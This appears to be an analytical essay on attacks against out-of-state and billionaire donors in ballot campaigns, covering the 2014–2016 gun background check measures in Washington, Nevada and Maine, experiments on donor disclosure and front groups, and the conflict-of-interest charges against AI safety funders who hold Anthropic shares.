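All three ballot measures required a private buyer and seller to meet at a licensed dealer, who would run the check. They exempted some transfers within families and some temporary loans, such as those at a shooting range. Fortune (2016) reported that the Nevada and Maine legislatures had passed background check bills in 2013 and that Republican governors had vetoed them.

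The table draws on Ballotpedia's *Washington Universal Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Initiative 594 (2014)* and its pages on the other two measures. The out-of-state shares count only large donors, including Everytown and the NRA, so the actual shares may be higher.

| | Washington, Initiative 594 (2014) | Nevada, Question 1 (2016) | Maine, Question 3 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised for the measure | $11.3 million | $19.8 million | $7.3 million |
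| Out-of-state share | 27% | 92% | 80% |
| Raised against it | $0.6 million | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Out-of-state share | 80% | 99% | About 90% |
| Opponents' wording | "Every Billionaire for Gun Control" | "Bloomberg's Question 1" | "Don't NYC My Maine Gun Rights" |
| Result | Passed with 59.3% | Passed with 50.45% | Failed with 48.2% |

Washington was unusual because it had billionaires of its own. Bill and Melinda Gates, Steve and Connie Ballmer, Paul Allen and the Seattle investor Nick Hanauer together gave almost $4 million, more than Everytown and Bloomberg did, although The Washington Times (2014) put Everytown's spending at more than $4 million. Opponents therefore emphasized the donors' wealth. Alan Gottlieb, who led the campaign for a rival initiative, said that "Every Billionaire for Gun Control" wanted to buy the election.

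Christian Sinderman, a consultant for the measure's supporters, answered that the donors lived in the state and cared about it, according to The Daily Herald's *Billionaires contribute big bucks to Initiative 594*. That was fair for the Gateses but not for Bloomberg, and it did not address the donors' influence. The campaign had received 9,133 contributions, but a handful of very rich donors and Everytown had supplied $6.6 million of the first $10.3 million. Seattle money may also have seemed foreign to people in the rest of the state. Early in the campaign, about 84% of the money came from ten ZIP codes in the Seattle area, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Restricting gun background checks*.

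The measure won easily, but its supporters raised almost 19 times as much as their opponents, and the NRA spent much less than it had against earlier gun measures in the state. The result does not show how well the attack on billionaires would have worked if opponents had spent more on it.

### Why Nevada's measure passed and Maine's failed

Nevada and Maine both voted on background checks for gun sales on November 8, 2016, after similar campaigns. In NRA-ILA's *Nevada* (2016) and *Maine* (2016), the NRA described each measure in nearly identical words as the "Bloomberg gun control initiative" and an "unnecessary and unenforceable proposal". It also warned Mainers about "Bloomberg's NYC propaganda". A Nevada county sheriff promised to stop outside groups from causing the "Californication" of the state's gun rights. Each state's governor opposed its measure, as did 16 of Nevada's 17 sheriffs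 and 12 of Maine's 16.

Dependence on Bloomberg's money does not by itself explain the different results, because Nevada's campaign relied on him more heavily than Maine's did. Everytown and Bloomberg personally gave 91 percent of the Nevada campaign's money, according to donor figures in Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*, while Everytown gave about 72 percent in Maine. Mainers may have resented Bloomberg more, but if voters had simply punished dependence on him, Nevada's measure should have done worse.

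Supporters also raised more money per vote in Nevada, about $18 for every vote cast on the measure, compared with less than $10 in Maine. That may have helped in Nevada, but opponents there also raised more, about $6 per vote compared with $1.70 in Maine. Supporters had a bigger fundraising advantage over opponents in Maine, almost six to one, compared with three to one in Nevada.

Maine's attitudes toward guns and hunting are probably a better explanation. In 2011 criminals there used guns less than half as often as the national average, according to Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016), so gun crime may have seemed remote. The newspaper also found that the vote resembled those of 2004 and 2014 on banning the main methods of hunting bears, when rural areas also led the opposition. The 2004 vote came two years before Bloomberg founded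 his mayors' coalition, so rural Mainers had reasons other than him to oppose restrictions they associated with hunting. In 2016 support for background checks ranged from 64 percent in Cumberland County, which includes Portland, to 27 percent in rural Piscataquis County.

Opponents in both states also objected to the measures' wording. Gun Owners of Maine said the measure's definition of a "transfer" was so broad that a person who left a rifle in a car with a friend could be committing a crime. The Maine Warden Service, which did not officially oppose the measure, worried it would be hard to enforce. Nevada's opponents complained that friends would have to visit a dealer twice, once to lend a gun and once to return it. These objections were reasonable. In Washington, the legislature later passed a bill to clarify what counted as a transfer.

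The results were also close. The two measures finished 2.25 percentage points apart, and Nevada's passed by 9,899 votes out of about 1.1 million. Polls in August or September had found 61 percent support in both states. With a gap this small, almost any of these differences could have put the two results on opposite sides of 50 percent.

It is impossible to tell from these two elections how many votes the attack on Bloomberg changed, because voters in both states also heard the sheriffs' warnings and the arguments about loans. In one Maine television advertisement, a sheriff also said that background checks were "already" law, which was true only of sales by dealers. A Yale survey that year found that 41 percent of Americans thought federal law required checks for every gun purchase. A Mainer who turned against the measure after seeing that advertisement may have thought it unnecessary, regardless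 of who funded the campaign for it. Support also fell in Washington, from 72 percent in an April poll to 59 percent in the election, even though much of the money there was local. Measuring the effect of the attack would require comparing similar groups of voters who heard the same arguments, with only some of them told who the donors were. Experiments on out-of-state donors try to do this.

### The opponents' money and other states' donors

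After the Maine vote, David Trahan of the Sportsman's Alliance of Maine credited a group of "ragtag volunteers" and said it was possible to win "without money". His side had far less money than its opponents, and plenty of Maine hunters and sheriffs agreed with him. But about 90 percent of his side's money came from the NRA, which is based in Virginia. The NRA set up a committee called "Don't NYC My Maine Gun Rights" and paid for it to warn Mainers about another national organization. The other committees on Trahan's side raised less than $100,000 between them, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*.

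Campaign filings can also omit some of this help. During the Washington campaign, an NRA spokeswoman estimated that the group had spent nearly twice what public reports showed, because the reports left out messages to its own members (Jenkins 2014, *NRA Says It's Very Committed To Defeating I-594*).

Out-of-state money is common in ballot campaigns. *Investment Without Return?* (Schroder 2025) analyzed contributions to campaigns on 667 ballot measures in 26 states between 2006 and 2022. About a third of the $10 billion total came from other states, mostly from organizations such as companies and unions. By that standard, Washington's background check campaign received a typical share of its money from out of state, while the campaigns in Nevada and Maine relied on such money unusually heavily.

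Schroder also looked at individuals who gave to campaigns in states where they could not vote. More than 86 percent of their contributions were for $100 or less, but these made up only 3 percent of the money. Contributions of more than $10,000 were less than 1 percent of the total number but about 86 percent of the money. A campaign and its critics can therefore both be right when the campaign says most of its out-of-state donors gave small amounts and the critics say a few rich people supplied most of the money.

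New Yorkers gave more than $106 million to campaigns in other states, the most of any state. Bloomberg is an extreme example of this common practice. Schroder suggests New Yorkers may give so much elsewhere because New York does not let its own citizens put laws on the ballot, so anyone who wants to change policy by popular vote has to do it in another state.

### Local sponsors and paid signatures

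Supporters answered the attacks mainly by having local people speak for the measures. In Washington, the official sponsor was Cheryl Stumbo, who had survived a shooting at a Jewish organization. In Maine, Judi Richardson submitted the petition. Her daughter Darien had died after being shot with a gun bought without a background check. Sean Geagan, the police chief of Bucksport, was another sponsor. The Las Vegas police union and an advisory board of more than 50 residents supported Nevada's campaign, according to Nevadans for Background Checks.

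These people had their own reasons to want the laws, so opponents could not fairly claim that only Bloomberg wanted them. But they could not have paid for a statewide campaign themselves. The Maine chapter of Moms Demand Action paid a company about $572,000 to collect signatures, or more than $9 for each signature the state required. Jeff McCabe, the Democratic majority leader of Maine's House of Representatives, accused the group of "purchasing themselves a ballot question". More than 65,000 Maine voters chose to sign, but most groups of residents who wanted a new law could not afford to ask that many people.

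Supporters also argued that guns sold privately in Maine contributed to violence in New York and Massachusetts. If so, New Yorkers had a legitimate interest in Maine's law. This argument answered the attack more directly than using a local spokesperson did, because it explained why an outsider would pay for the campaign.

### The flaw in Nevada's law

Opponents of Nevada's Question 1 had called it unenforceable, and the state was unable to enforce it for more than two years. The measure required dealers to contact the FBI's background check system for private sales, "and not the Central Repository", the state office that ran Nevada's other checks. Supporters had presented this as an advantage in the official voter guide, because the FBI's checks would cost Nevada taxpayers nothing. But in December 2016 the FBI refused to run them, saying that a state law could not dictate how it used federal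 resources. Adam Laxalt, the state's Republican attorney general, concluded that the state could not enforce the measure or substitute its own checks.

The state's fiscal analysts had warned of this problem in August 2016, in a note telling voters that the measure would require a new agreement with the FBI. NRA-ILA's *Nevada background check supporters like Wolfson still refuse to admit Question 1* (2017) reprinted a passage from the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* saying that the organizers, who had spent almost $20 million, should have spent more on a lawyer. That was a stronger criticism than any complaint about where Bloomberg lived, because voters had approved a law that did not work.

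The campaign sued the governor and Laxalt in October 2017 to make them carry out the law, but a judge dismissed the case the following August. In November 2018 Steve Sisolak, a Democrat, defeated Laxalt in the election for governor. In February 2019 the legislature passed a bill, almost entirely along party lines, that moved the checks from the FBI to the state. Sisolak signed it on February 15. Nevada does not allow changes to a voter initiative for three years, so legislators set the new law to take effect on January 2, 2020.

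## Whether attacks on donors change votes

No one can tell from the votes in Nevada and Maine how much the attacks on Bloomberg mattered, but researchers have run experiments on front groups and donor information. These suggest that exposing a hidden sponsor hurts the organization's reputation much more than it changes opinion on the policy. Donor information seems to sway voters mainly when they know little else about the choice, or when it reveals who would benefit. But most of the experiments were about companies or candidates' donors, not philanthropists who give openly.

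### When a front group loses its cover

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) studied three American groups whose names suggested goals they did not have. The National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, supported by the drug company Merck, opposed federal control of prescription prices. Keep America Beautiful, which Pepsi-Cola helped fund, wanted education and voluntary cleanups instead of regulations against litter.

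The experiment ran for four weeks with 204 students at three midwestern universities. In the first week, the researchers measured the students' opinions and assigned each student an issue on which they already favored government action. In the second week, 116 students chosen at random read a general warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an unrelated article. In the third week, everyone read a press release from a front group, and in the fourth, a news story that exposed the group and named its corporate sponsor.

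| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support among students who read the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Support among students who did not | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Corporate sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

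Pfau and colleagues concluded that exposing a front group "totally negates" its influence. That fits the average for all students, but more than half of them had read a warning two weeks earlier, which few real voters would have done. Among students who had not read the warning, the press release lowered support by 0.38 points and the exposure restored only 0.14, a little over a third.

The exposure lowered the front groups' credibility by almost a full point but raised support for government action by only 0.21. Readers can decide that an organization is dishonest and still find its argument about drug prices persuasive.

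Even these modest changes in opinion may not all be due to what the students read. The study had no comparison group that didn't see the exposure, so it can't show how far opinions would have recovered anyway as students forgot the press release. The researchers also assigned students to issues on which they had just expressed favorable views. Some of those ratings would have been unusually high by chance, and the average would probably have fallen in the next survey even without a press release. The researchers acknowledged that students' political opinions are less stable than older people's, and that people rarely read campaign messages as closely as the experiment required.

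Psychologists call an advance warning of this kind inoculation, because it is supposed to work like a vaccine. People who learn that misleading arguments are coming can prepare answers to them. After the press release, students who had read the warning supported government action 0.32 points more than the others, though they had started 0.11 points ahead. The researchers themselves called the effects modest. (They attributed the warning to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group they had made up.)

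Later research gave mixed results. In 2010, Robertson and colleagues did not find that inoculation protected people against front groups' messages, according to *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a University of Oklahoma dissertation. In the dissertation's own experiment with 226 students, those who had read a warning were better at identifying front groups. Both results could be right, since people can recognize a front group and still accept its message.

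In another experiment, people who used astroturf websites about global warming became less certain of its causes, and of humans' role in it, than people who used grassroots websites. The two kinds of site made different arguments, so the result does not show how much the grassroots disguise contributed. A company might have had a similar effect by publishing the same doubts on its own website.

### Trust in an honest campaign

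*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) offers some evidence from a Swiss case on whether people would have trusted the sponsors more if they had campaigned openly. Before a 2013 referendum on limiting executives' pay, a student job agency advertised for people to post online comments against the proposal. Recruits were to open email accounts under false names and pose as "critical citizens". The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the opposition campaign for Economiesuisse, the main Swiss business association. Economiesuisse denied involvement.

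In the experiment, some German business students read this story, set in an invented country. Others read a version in which a pro-business student association joined with the business lobby to argue against the proposal. On a seven-point scale, students rated their trust in the organization at an average of 2.82 in the astroturf story and 3.58 in the grassroots story. They also rated it less authentic in the astroturf story, at 3.30 compared with 3.74, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

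The difference in trust is large for an experiment of this kind, but the honest campaign also scored below 4, the middle of the scale. Students may have distrusted a business lobby campaigning on executives' pay however it behaved. If so, a sponsor that campaigns openly avoids further distrust but does not gain much trust.

Lock and Seele also found that students who thought such practices were common trusted the organizations less, including the honest one. They suggest that astroturfing may have made people suspicious of real grassroots campaigns. The relationship could also run the other way, because people who distrust lobbyists are more likely to assume that lobbyists often cheat. The researchers did not ask students how they would vote. Their sample was also small, with 82 valid answers from a class of 220 after they removed students who failed checks on comprehension or response quality.

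### What voters learn from a list of donors

Even when public filings list a ballot campaign's donors, voters may not know who those donors are. Telling them can change a vote only if the information is new to them and important enough to affect their decision. Primo (2013), in *Information at the Margin*, tested whether this information added to what voters knew.

His online survey asked 1,066 registered voters in Florida about an imaginary measure, based on one from Colorado, to end a state tax deduction for wages paid to unauthorized immigrants. One group received no background information. A second could open any of ten newspaper articles, a voter guide and two advertisements. A third could also open two articles about who had given money. Everyone then tried to say which side each of 13 organizations was on.

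People in the third group, who had access to the donor articles, correctly identified an average of 5.7 of the 13 organizations, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. The articles can hardly explain this difference, because only about one in ten people in the third group opened either of them. Each of those readers would have had to identify an extra eight or nine organizations to account for the whole difference. People who opened nothing also did better in the third group than in the second, so the groups probably differed by chance from the start.

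Primo therefore compared people according to what they had read. Compared with people who had no information, those who read only the voter guide identified 2.58 more organizations, and those who also read at least one donor article identified 2.62 more. He concluded that the donor articles added almost nothing. But these two groups had only about 17 and 25 people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. They had also chosen what to read, and people who open an article about campaign finance may already know more about politics.

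The stronger finding is that few people chose to read about donors. Only 7 or 8 percent of those who could open each donor article did so, fewer than for any other item, while about a third read the voter guide. A disclosure law that puts a donor's name in a public database will therefore reach few voters by itself. In an attack, however, opponents pay to show the name to people who would never have looked it up.

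The Institute for Justice, which challenges disclosure laws in court, paid for Primo's survey, and he presented the results as an expert witness in two states. He disclosed both facts in the article. They are good reasons to check his analysis, which readers can do using his published figures.

In *Following the Money?*, Boudreau and MacKenzie (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion about disclosure. They asked people about initiatives in a real election and gave some of them donor information directly. Others received the political parties' positions, policy information from a nonpartisan expert, or nothing extra. On average, donor information influenced opinions about as much as the parties' positions or the expert's information did.

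But it had a negligible effect on people who knew little about politics. They had trouble working out what the donors wanted and how that related to their own interests. Disclosure is often supposed to help these voters in particular, since they have the least other information.

Voters can interpret some donors more easily than others. Primo describes an earlier study of five California ballot measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew where the insurance industry or trial lawyers stood voted much like better-informed people. Voters need little political knowledge to guess why an insurance company cares about insurance law. A foundation's name may be less helpful, because its founder's old business often has nothing to do with the policy. Opponents who call the founder an out-of-state billionaire give voters an interpretation they might not have reached themselves.

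### Why other information swamps the donors

Voters rarely choose based on donors alone, so researchers can use a conjoint experiment to measure how much donors matter alongside other information. They ask people to choose between two options and randomly set each option's features, such as a candidate's party and largest donor. After collecting many choices, they can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an option's chances of being chosen.

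One such experiment recruited 390 adults in states that allow ballot initiatives. Everyone chose between imaginary candidates for governor after seeing five facts about each candidate's funding:

- the total raised
- the average donation
- the type of donor that gave most, such as a company or labor union
- the largest donor's share of the money
- whether most of the money came from inside the state

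Half of the participants saw only these facts. They tended to avoid candidates who had large average donations, depended heavily on one donor or raised most of their money in other states. The other half also learned each candidate's party, ideology and experience. In this second group, the advantage of local money was the only funding effect that remained statistically significant, and it was about a third as large as in the first group. The advantage of having a labor union as the largest donor was about a tenth as large.

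Donor information can have less effect on the final choice even if voters care about it just as much as before. Suppose a voter's preference for candidate B over candidate A is a score that varies around an average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the voter picks B whenever the score is above zero. If the average is zero, news about A's donors that raises it by 0.3 increases B's chance from 50 to about 62 percent. If the voter belongs to B's party and starts with an average of 2, the same news increases B's chance only from 97.7 to 98.9 percent, because the voter was already almost certain to choose B.

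The same participants also voted on four ballot measures after seeing how each side was funded. The measures would increase the minimum wage, legalize marijuana, tax carbon emissions and issue bonds for sewage works. With the four combined, the only funding fact with a significant effect was again whether most of the money came from inside the state, even though donors might be expected to matter more when there is no party label. Most people probably already had an opinion on legalizing marijuana before they saw the funding information.

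Support for sewage bonds, however, was higher when the campaign for them had raised more money and had a lower average donation. This is a tentative result from one of four issues, but it is what one would expect if donors matter more when voters have no firm opinion.

The participants' preference for local money is the best experimental evidence that attacking Bloomberg as a meddling New Yorker might work. But the experiment showed people where both campaigns' money came from, while an attack usually mentions only one side's. When both sides rely on outside money, as they did over background checks in Nevada, voters who know this cannot use local funding to choose between them. The attack may work best on voters who know about only one side's outside money.

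People also did not significantly penalize campaigns whose largest donor was listed as "not disclosed". Exposure did damage front groups in Pfau and colleagues' experiment, but the students in that study read a news story accusing the group of deception, while these participants saw a neutral line in a table. Voters may not find a missing name suspicious until someone tells them that the donor is hiding.

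This experiment also has limits. Only 15 percent of participants were Republicans, while 46 percent were Democrats. Participants saw no named donors, and a famous and controversial one might produce a stronger reaction. The category closest to a foundation-funded organization was "political advocacy group," which had no significant effect on the choice of candidate.

### When donors reveal what a measure is for

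The campaign for Washington's Initiative 1634 talked about keeping groceries affordable, but soda companies had supplied most of its money. For *The influence of campaign contribution disclosure on voter support for tax initiatives*, Barnes, Gramlich and Lee showed 147 potential voters a table of the main donors on each side in the week before the 2018 election. Support for the initiative tended to fall after people saw the table.

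This result can be reconciled with the conjoint experiment. Voters know roughly what a higher minimum wage would do, whoever pays for the advertisements, but a voter who had heard only about groceries could learn from the table that the initiative mattered a great deal to Coca-Cola. Knowing who the donors were helped voters understand the policy itself, which gave them a reason to change their minds besides disliking the donors.

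The evidence is limited. The experiment measured support before and after showing participants a table of corporate donations, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. And 147 people are too few to estimate precisely how a whole state would respond. The initiative passed even though public filings named its donors, but this does not contradict the experiment, because most voters probably never saw such a table.

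By the same reasoning, an attack on a foundation might work if it reveals, for example, that the foundation owns shares in a company that would profit from a law, since this could help voters understand why the law takes the form it does. Voters learn little about background checks from hearing that Bloomberg paid for a campaign to require them.

### Naming a nonprofit donor

*Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing openly philanthropic money. Lesenyie showed 327 university students real advertisements from California about three ballot measures. Some versions ended with a line naming the campaign and a major donor: the Sierra Club, the Nature Conservancy or the grocery chain Whole Foods. Lesenyie had some students first read a newspaper editorial on the opposite side, because voters usually hear more than one argument.

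Naming the donor made no significant difference when students saw only the advertisement. About three-quarters agreed with it either way. The editorials reduced agreement on all three measures, though the evidence was weaker on two of them. Naming the donor offset some of the drop in only one case.

That case was Proposition 16 of 2010, which would have required a two-thirds vote before a local government could set up its own electricity service. According to *Reading the Fine Print*, an earlier study of advertising disclosures, the power company Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) gave $46.4 million of the $46.5 million raised to support it. Among students who read an editorial supporting the measure, 49 percent agreed with an advertisement against it when the advertisement named no donor, compared with 67 percent when it named the Sierra Club as a donor.

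The experiment cannot show how much of those 18 percentage points came from the Sierra Club's reputation, because the line naming the club also named the campaign, Stop the PG&E Powergrab. Students who saw it learned about a trusted donor on one side and read an attack on the company behind the other. The Nature Conservancy had a slightly higher trust rating in an earlier survey of students, but naming it did nothing to counter the editorial about taxes and fees.

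Naming these donors did not hurt the campaigns. But Lesenyie had chosen them because similar students trusted them, and 217 of the 327 participants were Democrats. A conservative audience might have reacted badly to the Sierra Club. Other research has found that a nonprofit's involvement may not increase support for a policy when people disagree about it, and people disagree about the policy in nearly every campaign whose donors come under attack.

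A campaign may also gain more from a bland name than from one that identifies its donor. Lesenyie describes a 2012 experiment by Weber and colleagues that used an invented group called Citizens for a Safer America. Among people who liked the NRA, the invented group's endorsement was as persuasive as the NRA's own. A controversial philanthropist has a reason to hide his funding if an unknown name persuades his admirers as well as his own name would, without provoking his critics. But if his funding is discovered, he risks the damage to his reputation that Pfau and colleagues measured.

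### The missing experiment

Bloomberg's opponents told voters that a billionaire from another state was using his fortune to control how they lived. They did not reveal a secret sponsor or read out a neutral list of contributions. None of these experiments tested an attack like theirs. Students who saw the names of the Sierra Club and the Nature Conservancy did not learn about a foundation or a rich individual behind them, although both nonprofits receive philanthropic money.

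In a direct test, researchers would give all participants the same arguments for and against a measure, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would learn that a foundation had paid for the campaign, the second would see a hostile advertisement about the foundation's founder, the third would see that advertisement and the campaign's reply, and the fourth would hear nothing about donors. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the information from that of the attack. Repeating the test with a company as the donor would show whether voters care about financial gain or simply dislike large donations.

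The experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose about half of voters support a measure and an attack changes that share by two percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 9,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance. Primo's survey, the largest experiment whose size is given here, had 1,066 people in three groups. Conjoint experiments get more information from each participant, but they can also easily miss small effects.

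An experiment that finds no significant effect gives good reason to doubt that attacks on donors routinely change a large share of votes, but it does not rule out that they decided a close election. A two-point shift would have reversed the background check results in both Nevada and Maine.

### Giving officials a reason to act

These experiments tested students and members of the public, but an attack on a donor can also succeed with officials while voters pay little attention. Opponents have to persuade a majority to win a referendum, or keep the other side from getting one, but they may need only a few officials with the authority to stop a grant or start an investigation, if those officials can give a reason that colleagues or a court will accept.

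That reason often has to be more specific than "a billionaire paid for this". The tobacco industry used lobbying rules against the ASSIST coalitions, and Indian officials used a foreign-funding law against antismoking groups. Legal action of this kind was the main danger to those groups, and an experiment measuring how much voters trusted them would have missed it.

Officials can also use a donor as a reason for something they already wanted to do. A legislator who opposes a vaping rule may sincerely object to the Bloomberg grant behind it but would have voted against the rule anyway. The best evidence of influence would be officials who had supported a campaign, or had not taken a side, and changed their position after learning who funded it. Governor Hickenlooper's request that national gun-control groups stay out of Colorado comes closer to this, because he had signed the laws they were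 defending.

Officials can act against philanthropic money even when its donors are public. During the 2020 election, Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, publicly announced donations that nonprofits passed on to local election offices as grants. Republican critics argued that the grants had favored Democratic areas, and many states later banned or restricted private funding of election administration.

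Legislators could pass such a ban without proving that the grants had changed a result. They could argue that a private donor should not pay for a basic public duty, even if he gives openly and treats every county alike. Critics of the Bloomberg-funded lawyers in attorneys general's offices made a similar argument. Disclosing the grants does not answer this objection, because the public already knows who pays and the objection is to private funding itself. A better answer would be for the state to fund its election offices well enough that they don't need the donor.

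## AI safety advocacy and funders who own shares in AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety campaigns own shares in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic also calls for stricter regulation of its own industry and gives money to a group that campaigns for it. Critics of AI safety groups can therefore name Anthropic as the business that stands to profit, whereas Michael Bloomberg's critics have not identified a business of his that profits when a coal plant closes or a city taxes soda. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

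AI safety campaigners want governments to regulate the most advanced models, known as frontier models. They fear these models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Their opponents argue that the rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead the industry.

### The funders and their shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Its grantees included the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Many of the new AI policy groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to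 calculate which charitable gifts do the most good.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Anthropic and its staff, who are newer political donors, have supported Public First, a network of one advocacy group and several super PACs.

| Funder | Stake in Anthropic | Who holds it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
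| Moskovitz and Tuna | Forbes estimates: $500 million in November 2025; later, at most 0.8% of the company | A nonprofit that Forbes did not name; Moskovitz calls it "our foundation" | His statement and press estimates |
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investor; size unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Press reports that he invested |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 240 million shares each before the public offering | The founders, partly through trusts | Individual holdings, in the company's prospectus |
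| Other Anthropic employees | Shares and options, many of which they cannot sell or give away until spring 2027 | Individual employees | Holdings of top executives and directors only |

The figures for Moskovitz and Tuna come from Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which relays Forbes's reporting. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026, 0.8 percent would be worth $7.7 billion, about 15 times the earlier estimate. The company's value had risen quickly, and 0.8 percent is only an upper limit.

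Tax filings do not show which nonprofit owns the Anthropic shares. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available return. The return lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments into broad categories, and it does not name Anthropic. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organization. The couple could resolve this by publishing the number of shares and the name of the nonprofit that owns them.

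Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have personal as well as financial ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The holding listed for her in the prospectus includes his stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. WFTV values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price, which implies that the co-founders own about $140 billion and would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each. Each would therefore still have a large personal interest in the company's success.

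### What the charge has to show

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient for Anthropic's rivals and that the company's leaders were sincere. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, extended the charge to Moskovitz, claiming that stories about "AI doom" raised the value of his Anthropic shares, which then paid for more safety work and more such stories. Bass's post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported his claims without checking them.

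Critics charge that safety rules would hold back Anthropic's competitors, which would raise the value of Anthropic's shares and make the campaign's funders richer. Any of these steps could fail. A rule might burden Anthropic as much as its rivals, and funders might give the gains on their shares to charity. Critics who say the shares explain the funding also have to show that the funders would not have supported the same rules if they had owned no shares.

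The sums are large enough to take the charge seriously. If a law raised the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1 percent, a 0.8 percent stake would gain $120 million.

Moskovitz and Tuna's interest in AI safety cannot have begun as a way to protect their Anthropic shares. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded. But a sincere belief may be harder to give up once billions of dollars depend on it, even if the money is for charity.

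### Licensing, transparency and a slowdown

Whether a safety rule would enrich Anthropic's shareholders depends on the rule. The accusation is most plausible for licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to train or release a powerful model. If meeting the conditions cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but the rule would still slow a company that was about to catch up with the leaders.

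Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something close to licensing. He wants outside auditors to test models and governments to have the power to stop the release of those that fail safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

Licensing would also give officials power over Anthropic. ABC Color's *Anthropic dona hasta 40 millones de dólares a un grupo* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The government also briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. If Anthropic expects a licensing office to protect it from competition, it is relying on a government that has already used other powers against it.

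Transparency rules require developers to publish information about their safety tests and the risks of their models. They cost less than licensing and do not keep anyone out of the market, so they protect incumbents less. Anthropic might still benefit a little. It complains in its prospectus that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than "less transparent competitors", and requiring every developer to disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

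*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker one. A company that wanted the highest barrier to competitors would have done the opposite. Anthropic's choice is consistent with a more ordinary self-interest in supporting rules it finds acceptable. Lansing also cites a *Politico* report that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Few models would meet that test, so the bill would do little to keep out competitors, but it would also leave Anthropic free to release nearly any model.

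A slowdown could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on which companies had to slow down. If only Anthropic did, its rivals would overtake it. If every company had to slow down, Anthropic could keep its position and spend less on competing. But investors who value it at $1.5 trillion are paying for growth they expect, and a slowdown would delay that growth.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, AI safety writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also finds that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Strict limits on automated AI research would interfere with that plan and could leave the company paying for computers it could not fully use. Donors who own Anthropic shares and fund groups that want such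 limits are therefore probably acting against their financial interest.

Anthropic's prospectus similarly warns investors that the regulations the company advocates could raise its costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors". This is useful evidence because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But companies also list as many risks as their lawyers can identify in the risk section of a prospectus, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects to lose from regulation overall.

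### Foundation shares and laboratory money

Moskovitz replied to Bass, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." If that is right, it answers the claim that he is enriching himself, but the foundation still has an interest, because a rise in Anthropic's value would let it make more grants and have more influence over AI policy. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation faced a similar complaint about its shares in Johnson & Johnson, which sold nicotine replacement products. A foundation in this position could sell the shares or disclose them whenever it funds work on rules that would affect the company.

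Bass's main target was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free access to their models. That rule is stricter than the one the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World followed when Philip Morris International was its sole funder, but it does not rule out money from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company. Bass claims that the Moskovitz network supports METR, which has announced $71 million in new commitments over six months.

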